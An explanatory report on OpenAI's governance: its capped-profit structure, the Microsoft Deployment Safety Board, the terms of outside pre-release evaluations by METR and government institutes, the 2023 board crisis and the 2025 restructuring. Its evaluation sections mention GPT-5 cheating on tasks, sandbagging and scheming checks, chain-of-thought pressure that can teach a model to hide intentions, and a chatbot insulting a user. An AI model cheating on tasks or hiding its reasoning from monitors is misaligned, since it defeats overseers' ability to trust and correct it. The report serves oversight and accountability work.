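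Those directors controlled the partnership. OpenAI's investor and employee paperwork opened with a warning in large purple boxes. Everyone who signed accepted that the partnership's duty to the OpenAI Charter, a statement of the mission, came first, even if this cost them some or all of their financial stake. OpenAI said it was willing to merge with another organisation that shared its values, with reduced payouts or none, to avoid a race that put safety at risk. Greg Brockman, one of its founders, told Fortune that it could also refuse to license a technology if licensing it would go against the mission.

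The warning made it harder for investors to complain if the board sacrificed profit, but it gave them no reason to complain if the board sacrificed safety, since they would often gain from that. It also did not oblige the directors to stop any particular release, and the terms OpenAI announced did not require a second party's approval for one.

OpenAI had rules to stop directors from enriching themselves. Only a minority of the board could hold financial stakes in the partnership at one time, and only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions about payouts. In March 2019 the board had three employees and five outsiders. One outsider was Hoffman, whose charitable foundation had invested in the partnership, so the conflict rule may have mattered from the start.

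OpenAI had said that it might update this structure as the world changed. Irpan (2020), in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, asked how anyone could know that the cap on returns would not later rise from 100 times to 1,000, and whether directors with stakes might use their wealth to dominate the others. OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 removed the cap altogether, according to *OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public*.

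The directors' control also depended on the organisation's leaders keeping them informed. Tasha McCauley, who joined the board in 2018, testified in a deposition that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about the structure because it seemed designed to resist pressure from investors. But the directors came to doubt that they could trust what Altman told them, according to the Piedmont Exedra.

### The Deployment Safety Board

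In 2021, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models for safety and alignment before release, according to a document Microsoft prepared for a British government summit (Microsoft, 2023). A model that reached an agreed capability threshold needed a review before its first release or before either company deployed it in a product. Staff gave the board a file on the risks they had found and how they had dealt with them, including the results of adversarial tests and sometimes of outside evaluations. Microsoft then carried out its own safety review of the finished product.

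This was a contingent arrangement like those Aghion and Bolton studied, except that crossing the threshold led to a review rather than a transfer of control. Microsoft's description of the process did not name the board's members, explain how they voted, or say what happened if they said no. OpenAI and Microsoft signed the AGI clause in the same period, so the companies knew how to attach legal consequences to a capability.

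Several people involved have testified about OpenAI's safety reviews in Musk's lawsuit. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, Mira Murati, the company's former chief technology officer, said that Altman once wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. Helen Toner, a former director, said the board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time (Lopatto, 2026). Musk's lawyer also contended that Altman had released a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review. A governance expert hired by Musk's side criticised this conduct, but he assumed the lawyer's account was true, so his opinion is not evidence that it happened.

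Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 in India in 2022 without the joint board's approval, though the evidence comes mostly from journalists. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, The New Yorker found that Microsoft had quietly put the model into its Bing search engine there, reportedly against OpenAI's advice. Microsoft first denied this and later confirmed it, Madhyamam reported. The New Yorker drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents, which makes its account stronger than a single anonymous claim, but Madhyamam's version is second-hand.

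A book by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey also covers the test, and Business Today's *Inside Sam Altman's OpenAI ouster* (2025) connects it with the directors' loss of trust in Altman. Hagey reported a separate problem with the joint board. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

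In narrower public statements in early 2023, Microsoft said that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney* quoted the company as saying that the results had informed the new Bing. These statements do not establish which model Indian users were talking to in late 2022. In November of that year one of them, Deepa Gupta, posted replies from the chatbot on Microsoft's support forum, including "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the replies were authentic, though they resembled those that other users received after the launch.

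Microsoft's later statement that the joint board reviewed GPT-4 is compatible with the press accounts, because the review could have come after the test began. The India trials started before the board existed, so someone at Microsoft might have seen adding a new model to them as a continuation rather than a release, even though the new model was what needed review.

### What the terms lacked

A binding version of the Deployment Safety Board would have needed a definition of release that included small trials, a rule that neither company could proceed without written approval, and a penalty for breaking that rule. If Microsoft did proceed without approval, OpenAI's obvious response was to withdraw the model, but OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money and computing power. A smaller penalty fixed in advance, such as suspending the trial until the board had voted, would have been easier to use.

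Deadlines matter because delay usually favours one side. A review board with no deadline could hold up a product indefinitely, which gives managers a reason to bypass it. The companies could have given the board 30 days and treated silence as a refusal, with a right to resubmit. DeepMind needed a deadline in its talks with Google because delay suited Google. Its founders might have insisted in 2014 that an independent trust would receive certain voting rights if the parties had not agreed on a new structure within three years. Google would then have had to bargain to avoid that result.

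None of these arrangements clearly gave an outsider the right to complain. Google and DeepMind could have revised their agreement privately, and Microsoft and OpenAI could have waived a review that both found inconvenient. State attorneys general could question OpenAI's use of its charitable assets but had no role in decisions about a particular model. An outside evaluator with a copy of each review file and the right to take a missed review to an arbitrator would have been harder to ignore than Gupta, who could complain only on Microsoft's own support forum.

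## What outside evaluators were allowed to see and publish (2022 to 2025)

OpenAI let one outside group test GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. The group, then called ARC Evals after the Alignment Research Center, is now METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do without human help. It tested several early versions but never received the released version, which handled longer texts and solved problems better. It also could not fine-tune the model (train it further on a particular task), which can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. In the system card, the safety report that accompanied GPT-4, OpenAI admitted that the group would need both kinds of access before anyone could reliably judge the model's riskier abilities.

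METR later asked people not to say that it had audited GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes both projects as informal pilots or research collaborations under a non-disclosure agreement. METR had no right to report its findings to anyone outside the companies, and nobody had formally agreed that the findings would influence a release.

Even this access then seems to have ended. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists no evaluations between March 2023 and August 2024. A May 2024 blog post, *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, found no sign that METR had had special access since the first half of 2023, although many people working on AI safety assumed that it saw new models routinely. Access then improved quickly, and between August 2024 and November 2025 METR published nine evaluations in partnership with OpenAI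 or Anthropic. It also published three on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, without the companies' involvement.

### The government institutes

On 29 August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute announced separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after public release. The institute and the companies would also study how to test models and reduce their risks, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements together with its British counterpart.

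*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) notes that the memoranda were not legally binding. If a company had released a model without showing it to the institute, the institute could have complained but not sued. NIST's announcement did not define what counted as a major model, set a minimum testing time, or give the institute a right to publish its findings or delay a release.

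The British arrangements were even looser at first. Press reports and government releases claimed that developers had promised pre-release model access to the UK's AI Safety Institute (UK AISI, since renamed the AI Security Institute). The May 2024 blog post tentatively traced these claims to a session at the British government's AI summit, where the companies had made no specific commitments. It cited one recent case, in which Google DeepMind gave UK AISI what the post called minimal access.

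By 2025 UK AISI was working much more closely with OpenAI. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's account, reports that in May the institute began attacking the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. UK AISI had testing resources that the public lacked and met OpenAI roughly once a week. After each round, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and the institute attacked them again. OpenAI also worked with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which had succeeded the US institute. Because the account is OpenAI's own, it is better evidence that the access existed than that it made the products much safer.

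Government testers have leverage that small nonprofits lack, because a company may need a government's help to find out whether its model could help someone build a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, says outside testing may be particularly helpful in specialised or classified areas where developers may not have the necessary data.

### The terms of an evaluation agreement

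OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) contains excerpts from the company's contracts with outside testers. The testers could not easily have published the excerpts themselves, because one excerpt makes the agreement's terms confidential too.

Testing before release usually starts with a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training. By default, OpenAI provides models that it intends to release, and it gives deeper access when it thinks the evaluation requires it. For GPT-5, groups testing cyber and biological risks tried versions with and without safeguards. Testing without safeguards matters because a safeguard may stop a tester with limited time but not a determined attacker. The May 2024 post suggested that a developer should either switch each safeguard off for the test or explain why attackers could not bypass it.

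Several groups could also read GPT-5's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. They used it to look for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and scheming (hiding what the model is trying to do). Apollo Research, which specialises in studying scheming, published a report on OpenAI's earlier model o1 after OpenAI had reviewed the report. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI listed Apollo, METR, Pattern Labs and both government institutes as outside testers it had worked with, and pointed to the system card for its model o3.

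Testers also have reason to keep their questions private, because a developer that sees them could train its next model to answer them. Some testers therefore ask for zero data retention, under which the developer keeps no record of the test. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) uses the term "mutual privacy problem" for cases where each side needs information that the other would rather keep private.

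OpenAI's excerpts set no minimum testing time. Google let outside groups test its Gemini 1.5 Pro model for several weeks in 2024. Some groups worked full-time and others one to three days a week, so the length of the testing period is a poor measure of how much testing took place.

Whether a test result is confidential depends on which version of the model produced it. Under one excerpt, everything a tester learns from a non-public model is OpenAI's confidential information, and a version is non-public if OpenAI has not released it by the proposed publication date. Suppose a tester finds that a model refuses to help make a pathogen, but gives useful help once OpenAI has removed its safeguards. After the launch, the refusal is no longer confidential under this excerpt, but the finding about useful help still is, because OpenAI never releases the version without safeguards. A tester with deeper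 access can therefore learn more without being free to disclose more.

Another excerpt, apparently from a different kind of agreement, ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. Two years is a long time in AI; METR's reports on GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 came out less than two years apart. The same excerpt lets a tester disclose what a law or court order requires, but the tester must try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. None of the published excerpts lets a tester warn a regulator on its own initiative.

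OpenAI also requires testers to get its written approval before they publish their work. It says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpt does not limit approval to those grounds or set a deadline for OpenAI to respond. The agreement that ends after two years lets researchers publish non-commercial work without approval if the results come only from a version that anyone can use.

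Payment varies more. OpenAI offers every outside tester money or free use of its models, and says this compensation never depends on the results. Google paid the groups that tested Gemini 1.5 Pro. METR refuses payment for its evaluations and is funded mainly by donations, but acknowledges that developers give it a significant number of free tokens, the units of text in which they measure use of a model. These can be worth a lot, since METR let one model use up to 32 million tokens on each attempt at a task. The threat of losing access to unreleased models is probably stronger than the threat of losing free tokens, because METR could try to raise the money to buy tokens, but only the developer could give it access to an unreleased model.

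The published excerpts do not cover liability or termination, although either could decide whether an evaluation goes ahead. A model given hacking tasks might attack a third party's computer, and the agreement would need to settle who pays for the damage. In August 2026 METR (2026) said that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of such attacks. A developer that can end an agreement at any time could do so after seeing a draft it dislikes. A right to finish and publish work already begun would help protect the tester, and a promise of access to the next model would protect it further.

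### Three engagements in 2025

The terms on what METR could see and publish varied considerably within a few months, across its work on GPT-5, on OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and on an Anthropic report about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Anthropic's risk report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Interim report to OpenAI on 1 August, publication on 7 August | 10 days from first access to a draft, 15 to publication | 67 days from the first draft METR received to the last |
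| Access | The model, its reasoning, and answers to a checklist | Two checkpoints, visible reasoning, and answers to a checklist | Unredacted report, internal review and other records, answers to a checklist, and staff |
| Withheld from the public | Checklist details, some longer extracts of reasoning, and context about the interim report | Some details of OpenAI's answers, and confidential information behind a forecast | Checklist answers, and details of training, data filtering and internal research |
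| Who reviewed METR's text | OpenAI | OpenAI's communications and legal teams, which had to approve it | Anthropic, which made no changes |

For GPT-5, METR introduced an "assurance checklist" of questions about things a tester cannot observe, such as whether the company's training might have taught the model to hide its reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) said that OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. METR also had an AI system read GPT-5's reasoning, and the system caught many cases of the model cheating on tasks. Sato, a METR employee, listed what the published report left out and said that the omissions did not affect its conclusions or tone.

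The test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 was more hurried. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November and another on 7 November. OpenAI said on 11 November that the second was final, but warned METR the next day that a bug might have affected it and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR shared a preliminary report on 14 November. Unless the report refers to an early checkpoint, its results come from runs after the warning.

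METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 2 hours 42 minutes, with a plausible range from 75 minutes to almost six hours. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it has a 50% chance of completing. METR then projected the trend forward six months and concluded that further development along this path posed a low risk of AI systems speeding up AI research more than tenfold or surviving on their own outside human control.

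This conclusion depended partly on assurances from OpenAI. The company told METR that it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it knew of no evidence that would contradict METR's main results. METR stated that it had assumed these claims were true without independently verifying them.

METR could check more at Anthropic. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. From 20 August, a small team at METR examined unredacted drafts of the report. It also saw an internal critique by another Anthropic team, sample data from tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 did not need stricter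 safeguards for autonomous systems. This review was closer to an audit than to an evaluation, because METR mainly examined Anthropic's argument and the evidence for it.

The most useful result came from METR's follow-up on one of Anthropic's checklist answers. Anthropic had said that its training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A tester who had to accept the first answer would have relied on an assumption that may have been false, even though Anthropic apparently gave the answer in good faith.

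METR also wanted to check the answers with employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. METR interviewed only one person, who did not substantially contradict the company, so the check was weak, though the method was promising. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into one model than another. It needed permission to discuss Opus 4 with Apollo Research, which had tested an early checkpoint. Without such permission, two evaluators could each have part of a worrying finding and not realize it.

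Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the company's redactions to the report and the reasons for them. METR judged that the redactions were justified, and Anthropic marked each one in the published text. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was low but thought that Opus 4 could in theory reason towards bad ends without this becoming obvious in Anthropic's tests. An earlier version of the review listed six significant and 17 minor issues. The final version listed three significant and nine minor ones, after Anthropic had changed its own report to address many of METR's criticisms.

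### Complaints about access and the developers' reply

The two days between the bug warning and the preliminary report are the clearest example of a short window. METR could have refused to publish until it had more time, but OpenAI could have launched without the report. A right to see the final version is also of little use to a tester if the developer can, in the last week, declare a version final and then cast doubt on it.

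Evaluators depend on developers' goodwill because they develop their tests before they have access. The May 2024 post estimated that specialists spend around 10,000 hours developing a set of tests. They can run these on public models independently, but they need the developer's cooperation to run them before release. This exposes them to a form of hold-up. A developer has little reason to demand money from a nonprofit, but it might hope for gentler wording in return for access to its next model.

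There is no evidence that METR gave way to such pressure. It said that neither company's review led it to change its conclusions, takeaways or tone. It also had an informal understanding with each company that the review was for protecting confidential information. The best evidence that OpenAI kept to this understanding is a footnote it approved in the report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In it, METR warned readers that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public therefore should not rely on the evaluation as robust formal oversight. But readers only see reports that developers have let through, and if a developer had blocked one, a confidentiality clause might have stopped the tester from saying so.

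The conclusions of a single audit can also become misleading within days or weeks, Brundage and colleagues warn, if the model, the software around it or the way people use it changes. METR's forecast in November 2025 covered six months and assumed no algorithmic breakthrough or especially large increase in computing power. If OpenAI had made such a breakthrough in January 2026, none of its published terms would have required it to tell METR or invite it back.

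Developers reply that every outsider with access is another way for secrets to leak. METR's experience gives this argument some support. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used for public models and ran up a large bill in credits. In May they probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. It restricts access to confidential information even within the organisation, using six levels from public to internally siloed (METR, 2026).

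The argument about trade secrets is also partly right. METR agreed that the details Anthropic had redacted would plausibly have helped competitors, and it thinks developers can reasonably check reports for sensitive technical information.

Launches also cause practical problems. Anthropic had said that working with METR required significant science and engineering support. A commenter on the May 2024 post who appeared to have first-hand knowledge wrote that Anthropic was rebuilding the systems that ran its models while METR needed them to stay available, and that both organisations kept changing their points of contact. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Someone at an unnamed developer reportedly called outside evaluators very slow and much worse than the company's own staff at bringing out a model's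 abilities.

Most outside evaluators lack the resources to run some tests. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download and modify, OpenAI trained versions of it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. Few other organisations could have run experiments of this size, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results. It recorded which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. The developer still controls the experiment under this arrangement, but readers can at least see where the reviewers disagreed with it.

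None of these replies explains why a developer needs an unlimited right to approve a tester's conclusions. The parties could agree on a list of secrets, give the developer ten days to remove them, and require it to mark each deletion. Anthropic's practice in 2025 came fairly close to this, though it still depended on Anthropic's cooperation. Testers could also get access earlier. The commenter who described the trouble at Anthropic proposed that whenever ten people at a developer can use a model, at least one person at METR should be able to use it too. Testing would then start when internal use does and depend much less on the launch date.

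When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol the following June, it had deeper access, including to a version that OpenAI called "railfree", but OpenAI's communications and legal team still had to approve the text.

### A safe harbour for independent testers

Researchers without an agreement with the developer can test a released product through an ordinary account and publish without anyone's approval. But to find out whether a safeguard works, they have to try to break it, which the developer's terms of use may forbid. The developer could close their accounts or threaten to sue. A legal safe harbour would protect people who test in good faith. Legislators could create one, or a developer could promise not to take action against such testers.

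The protection needs limits, because if it covered every claim, a careless tester who harmed a bystander might owe nothing, and the bystander might have nobody else to sue. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend targeted safe harbours that avoid this gap in liability and apply only to auditors who follow established best practices. In January 2026 they still listed this among their eight next steps for policymakers, developers and others, so it was not yet general practice.

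In *Early access for safety testing*, OpenAI invited researchers to apply to try its next models before release. Successful applicants see more than they would under a safe harbour, but OpenAI chooses them, and a company is unlikely to choose its harshest critics.

A safe harbour would not have given METR most of what it lacked either. It would stop a developer from punishing someone for testing a public product, but would not oblige the developer to share an unreleased model, its reasoning or the company's records. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, asked for a stronger right in a comment on the May 2024 post. It wanted the US government to require developers to give organisations like itself access before release, because otherwise each developer could decide whether to do so.

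## OpenAI's board crisis and the conditions on its restructuring (2023 to 2026)

OpenAI's nonprofit board had legal control of the whole company and could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Less than five days later, OpenAI announced his return, and three of those four directors left the board.

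### Why the right to dismiss Altman failed

The board's right to dismiss Altman worked. He lost his job at once, and no investor persuaded a court to reverse the decision. But most of the company's value lay in staff who could resign, and the company ran on Microsoft's computers.

Greg Brockman, whom the directors had removed as chairman, resigned the same day. The following Monday, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research group, and it told OpenAI's staff that it had jobs for them too. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned.

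An engineer who resigns alone in protest gives up a salary and probably changes nothing. Microsoft's offer removed most of that risk. The staff also had money at stake, because investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. An employee who planned to sell shares worth $2 million, for example, could expect that money if Altman came back, but if the dismissal stood, the sale would probably collapse and the shares might soon be worth very little. Signing the letter carried almost no risk, since a signatory could still decide to stay. Many of them may simply have thought that the board had behaved badly, and the directors, who explained little in public, gave them few reasons to think otherwise.

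On Friday the directors were choosing between OpenAI with Altman and OpenAI without him. By Monday, keeping him out probably meant that most of the staff would rebuild their work inside Microsoft, which already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and was not controlled by a nonprofit. A director who still wanted Altman gone could reasonably conclude that the mission would be better off with him back. As in Moore and Hart's work on renegotiation, the threat to keep him out gave the board little bargaining power, because carrying it out would probably hurt the board's own mission.

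The directors won some concessions in exchange for agreeing to Altman's return. Altman and Brockman stayed off the new board at first, Adam D'Angelo, who had voted for the dismissal, kept his seat, and OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after the investigators concluded that his conduct had not required his removal.

Microsoft had put billions into OpenAI without a seat on its board. After the crisis it gained a non-voting observer, who could attend meetings and read confidential papers, and would presumably have given Microsoft some warning of another dismissal. Microsoft gave up the observer seat in July 2024, while competition authorities in the United States and Europe were examining its relationship with OpenAI, and said that the new board had made enough progress that it no longer needed an observer. It lost little by leaving, because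 its leverage in 2023 had come from its computers, its licence and its ability to hire OpenAI's staff, and it still had all three.

### Money with a deadline

The crisis also started OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, and the investors could turn their stake into debt if the company had not restructured within two years. In March 2025 the Japanese group SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, with a shorter deadline for restructuring.

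| | October 2024 round | SoftBank's 2025 commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $6.6 billion | Up to $40 billion, with $10 billion first and the rest around the end of the year |
| Deadline for restructuring | October 2026 | 31 December 2025 |
| If OpenAI missed it | Investors could reclaim their money as debt | The total could fall to $20 billion |

SoftBank meant its deadline to put pressure on OpenAI, but by making delay expensive, the deadline also strengthened everyone else whose consent OpenAI needed. Suppose a state official asks for a safety condition that OpenAI expects to cost it $3 billion over the years. In January OpenAI can refuse and keep talking, but in mid-December a refusal could cost it $20 billion of investment, so it would do better to accept. The deadline therefore helped the two attorneys general who were reviewing the restructuring, as well as Microsoft, which had to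 agree to new terms of its own.

The pressure the deadline put on OpenAI depended on whether SoftBank would have enforced it. By October 2025 investors were buying employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $500 billion. At that price, the stake that SoftBank could have declined to buy for $20 billion was worth roughly $33 billion, so SoftBank would probably have preferred to grant an extension. The investors of 2024 had even less reason to ask for their money back, since the company's valuation had more than tripled. Still, OpenAI could not be certain that all of these investors would be patient, and it was planning to spend the money.

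The officials also had something to lose from delay. The first condition in California's agreement with OpenAI requires the company and the nonprofit to keep their headquarters in the state, and the preamble credits OpenAI with thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in economic benefits. The official who supervised the charity's assets therefore also represented a state that wanted to keep a large employer. Nobody outside the talks can say whether that interest softened the other terms.

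### The recapitalisation of October 2025

OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024, a week after OpenAI announced the $6.6 billion funding round, and hired a financial adviser, Moelis, and independent lawyers. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, ran his own investigation. In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions", but by then the company had already agreed that the nonprofit would stay in control. Jennings said she and Bonta had prompted the change. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, also acknowledged that the plan had changed in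 discussions with the two states.

The final deal, announced on 28 October 2025, turned the business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation received about 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%.

The foundation controls OpenAI through a separate class of stock, Class N, which carries the right to appoint the company's directors. OpenAI can therefore sell more shares and dilute the foundation's 26% stake without weakening the foundation's control of the board. Anthropic also has stock called Class N, but it carries almost no votes.

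Investors got the cap on their profits removed. The nonprofit had been entitled to everything above the cap, and now owns a fraction of the whole company. To see what this changed, suppose the caps had limited investors and employees to a combined $1 trillion, and ignore later share sales.

| Value of the company | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Foundation's 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $800 billion | nothing | $208 billion |
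| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | about $350 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The foundation does better under the new terms if OpenAI is only one of the world's largest companies, but much worse if AI makes it far larger than any company has ever been. A warrant recovers some of that loss by giving the foundation extra shares if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. The original cap was designed for the extreme case, so removing it mattered most to people who thought that case was likely.

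OpenAI could satisfy both its investors and the attorneys general because the investors' deadlines concerned their cash-flow rights, while the attorneys general cared most about control rights. If SoftBank had insisted on electing directors, OpenAI would have had a much harder time satisfying both.

### What the attorneys general asked for

Under Delaware law, Jennings represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. She listed her conditions in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Bonta and OpenAI signed the California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which covers most of the same conditions in more detail.

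Both states required the foundation to keep control of the company's board. The foundation has the sole power to appoint directors and can also remove them. Neither text describes the power to remove as "sole", so other stockholders might share it, although they could not choose a replacement. The company also needs the foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell itself or its material assets, or create most kinds of new stock that can vote on directors. But the foundation holds these rights only while it keeps its Class N stock, and California let the foundation's own board decide whether to give up that stock.

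The company's mission must be identical to the nonprofit's, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The company must also publish the OpenAI Charter and use its principles. In the Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it. Neither state's conditions specify who decides whether a rival has come that close.

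On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission. This overrides the ordinary rule for a public benefit corporation, whose directors balance the mission against stockholders' returns. If an early release would earn $5 billion but add some risk of a serious accident, OpenAI's directors would have to ignore the $5 billion, including the foundation's share as a stockholder.

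Directors could still vote for the release. A director might sincerely believe that a delay would deny patients a useful medical tool or let a less careful rival take the lead, and both are mission-based reasons. The rule also applies only if the board recognises that a decision concerns safety. If managers shorten a four-week test to two weeks to meet a launch date, they may describe this as a scheduling decision. A director's reasons are also hard to verify, so a board that cared about the money could usually record a different reason in the minutes.

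The Safety and Security Committee has the most concrete powers. When OpenAI formed it in May 2024, it could only make recommendations to the full board. That September, Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair and Altman left the committee. The committee and the full board could then delay a release together, according to The Decoder.

Under the 2025 conditions, the committee belongs to the foundation and can require safety measures throughout OpenAI, including halting a release, even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. OpenAI can rewrite those thresholds without outside approval, so a committee that only checked compliance with them would be much weaker.

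California added a contract between the foundation and the company that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's safety decisions. This is stronger than a power to halt because a launch should wait until the committee approves it, rather than go ahead by default when the committee has not finished its review. The Deployment Safety Board that OpenAI set up with Microsoft in 2021 had no such published rule. OpenAI must send the contract to Bonta, but outsiders have not seen it and do not know which decisions it covers.

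Kolter cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and must receive everything its directors receive, including safety information. If staff do not report an incident to the directors, this condition does not ensure that Kolter learns of it.

The notice and information duties in California's memorandum are more specific than Delaware's, which require only advance notice of significant changes in governance.

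| What Bonta's office or the public receives | When |
|---|---|
| Notice of a change of control, a change of mission, weaker Class N rights, or headquarters leaving California | At least 21 days before the foundation consents |
| Notice of material changes to the safety committee's authority | In advance, with no fixed period |
| The contract on the safety committee's approval right, and material amendments | Promptly |
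| Meetings with senior people at the company | Quarterly, or more often if needed |
| Meetings with the foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee | Twice a year |
| A public report on progress towards the mission | At least once a year |

The 21 days start only once the notice contains all the material facts, and Bonta can hire experts to examine the proposal at the foundation's expense. That funding protects the review from the lack of money that often weakens outside checks. The memorandum does not give him a veto, so to stop a proposal he would have to persuade OpenAI or go to court. A later section covers his chances in court.

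The conditions also require a majority of the company's directors to be independent, although the company's own board judges who is. Directors who sit on both the company's and the foundation's boards must take annual training in their separate duties. Within a year, at least one director besides Kolter had to serve only on the foundation's board. The company must give the foundation the staff, technology and services it reasonably needs, without charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. OpenAI must also continue to reduce risks to teenagers.

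### The critics' case and OpenAI's replies

The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Altman's dismissal is a counterexample, but his reinstatement supports Weissman's suspicion that the nonprofit cannot enforce its decisions.

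Other critics saw some benefit in the deal. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who had helped organise letters against the restructuring, saw two "silver linings" in the mission-only rule and the committee's power to halt releases, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*. His coalition has since tracked how OpenAI carries out the terms. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) described the restructuring as a major loss for the public but called the mission-only rule the most important concession.

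The coalition's most serious complaint is that nearly the same people sit on both boards. The foundation's directors are supposed to supervise the company's directors, so most of them would be supervising themselves. The coalition also found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and the members of the safety committee are part-time. The memorandum already lets the foundation's board insist on the staff it needs. If the committee is short of help, the foundation's directors have either not asked for it or not thought it necessary, which makes the overlap between the boards look worse.

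OpenAI has answered part of this complaint. On 9 September 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano to the foundation's board and its safety committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. He was advising the US government's AI testing centre when he joined, and the OpenAI Foundation said he would recuse himself at the centre from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

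After his appointment, two of the foundation's 11 directors did not sit on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the deal, judged that this met the minimum requirement but not the intent behind it. California's wording called for one more "current" director to serve only on the foundation's board, which could mean that an existing director had to leave the company's board. OpenAI added a new director instead, and the review accepted that this was enough.

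According to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, Kolter said in an interview soon after the deal that the conditions largely confirmed powers the committee already had. But the agreement also limited OpenAI's control over the committee, which the company had created and could have abolished on its own. The foundation must now give Bonta notice before any material change to the committee's authority, and neither he nor OpenAI can end the memorandum alone.

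### Has the safety committee used its power?

In that interview Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings were confidential. In 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he testified that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", and that its requests for more information had delayed models on many other occasions. He said the committee had met no pushback.

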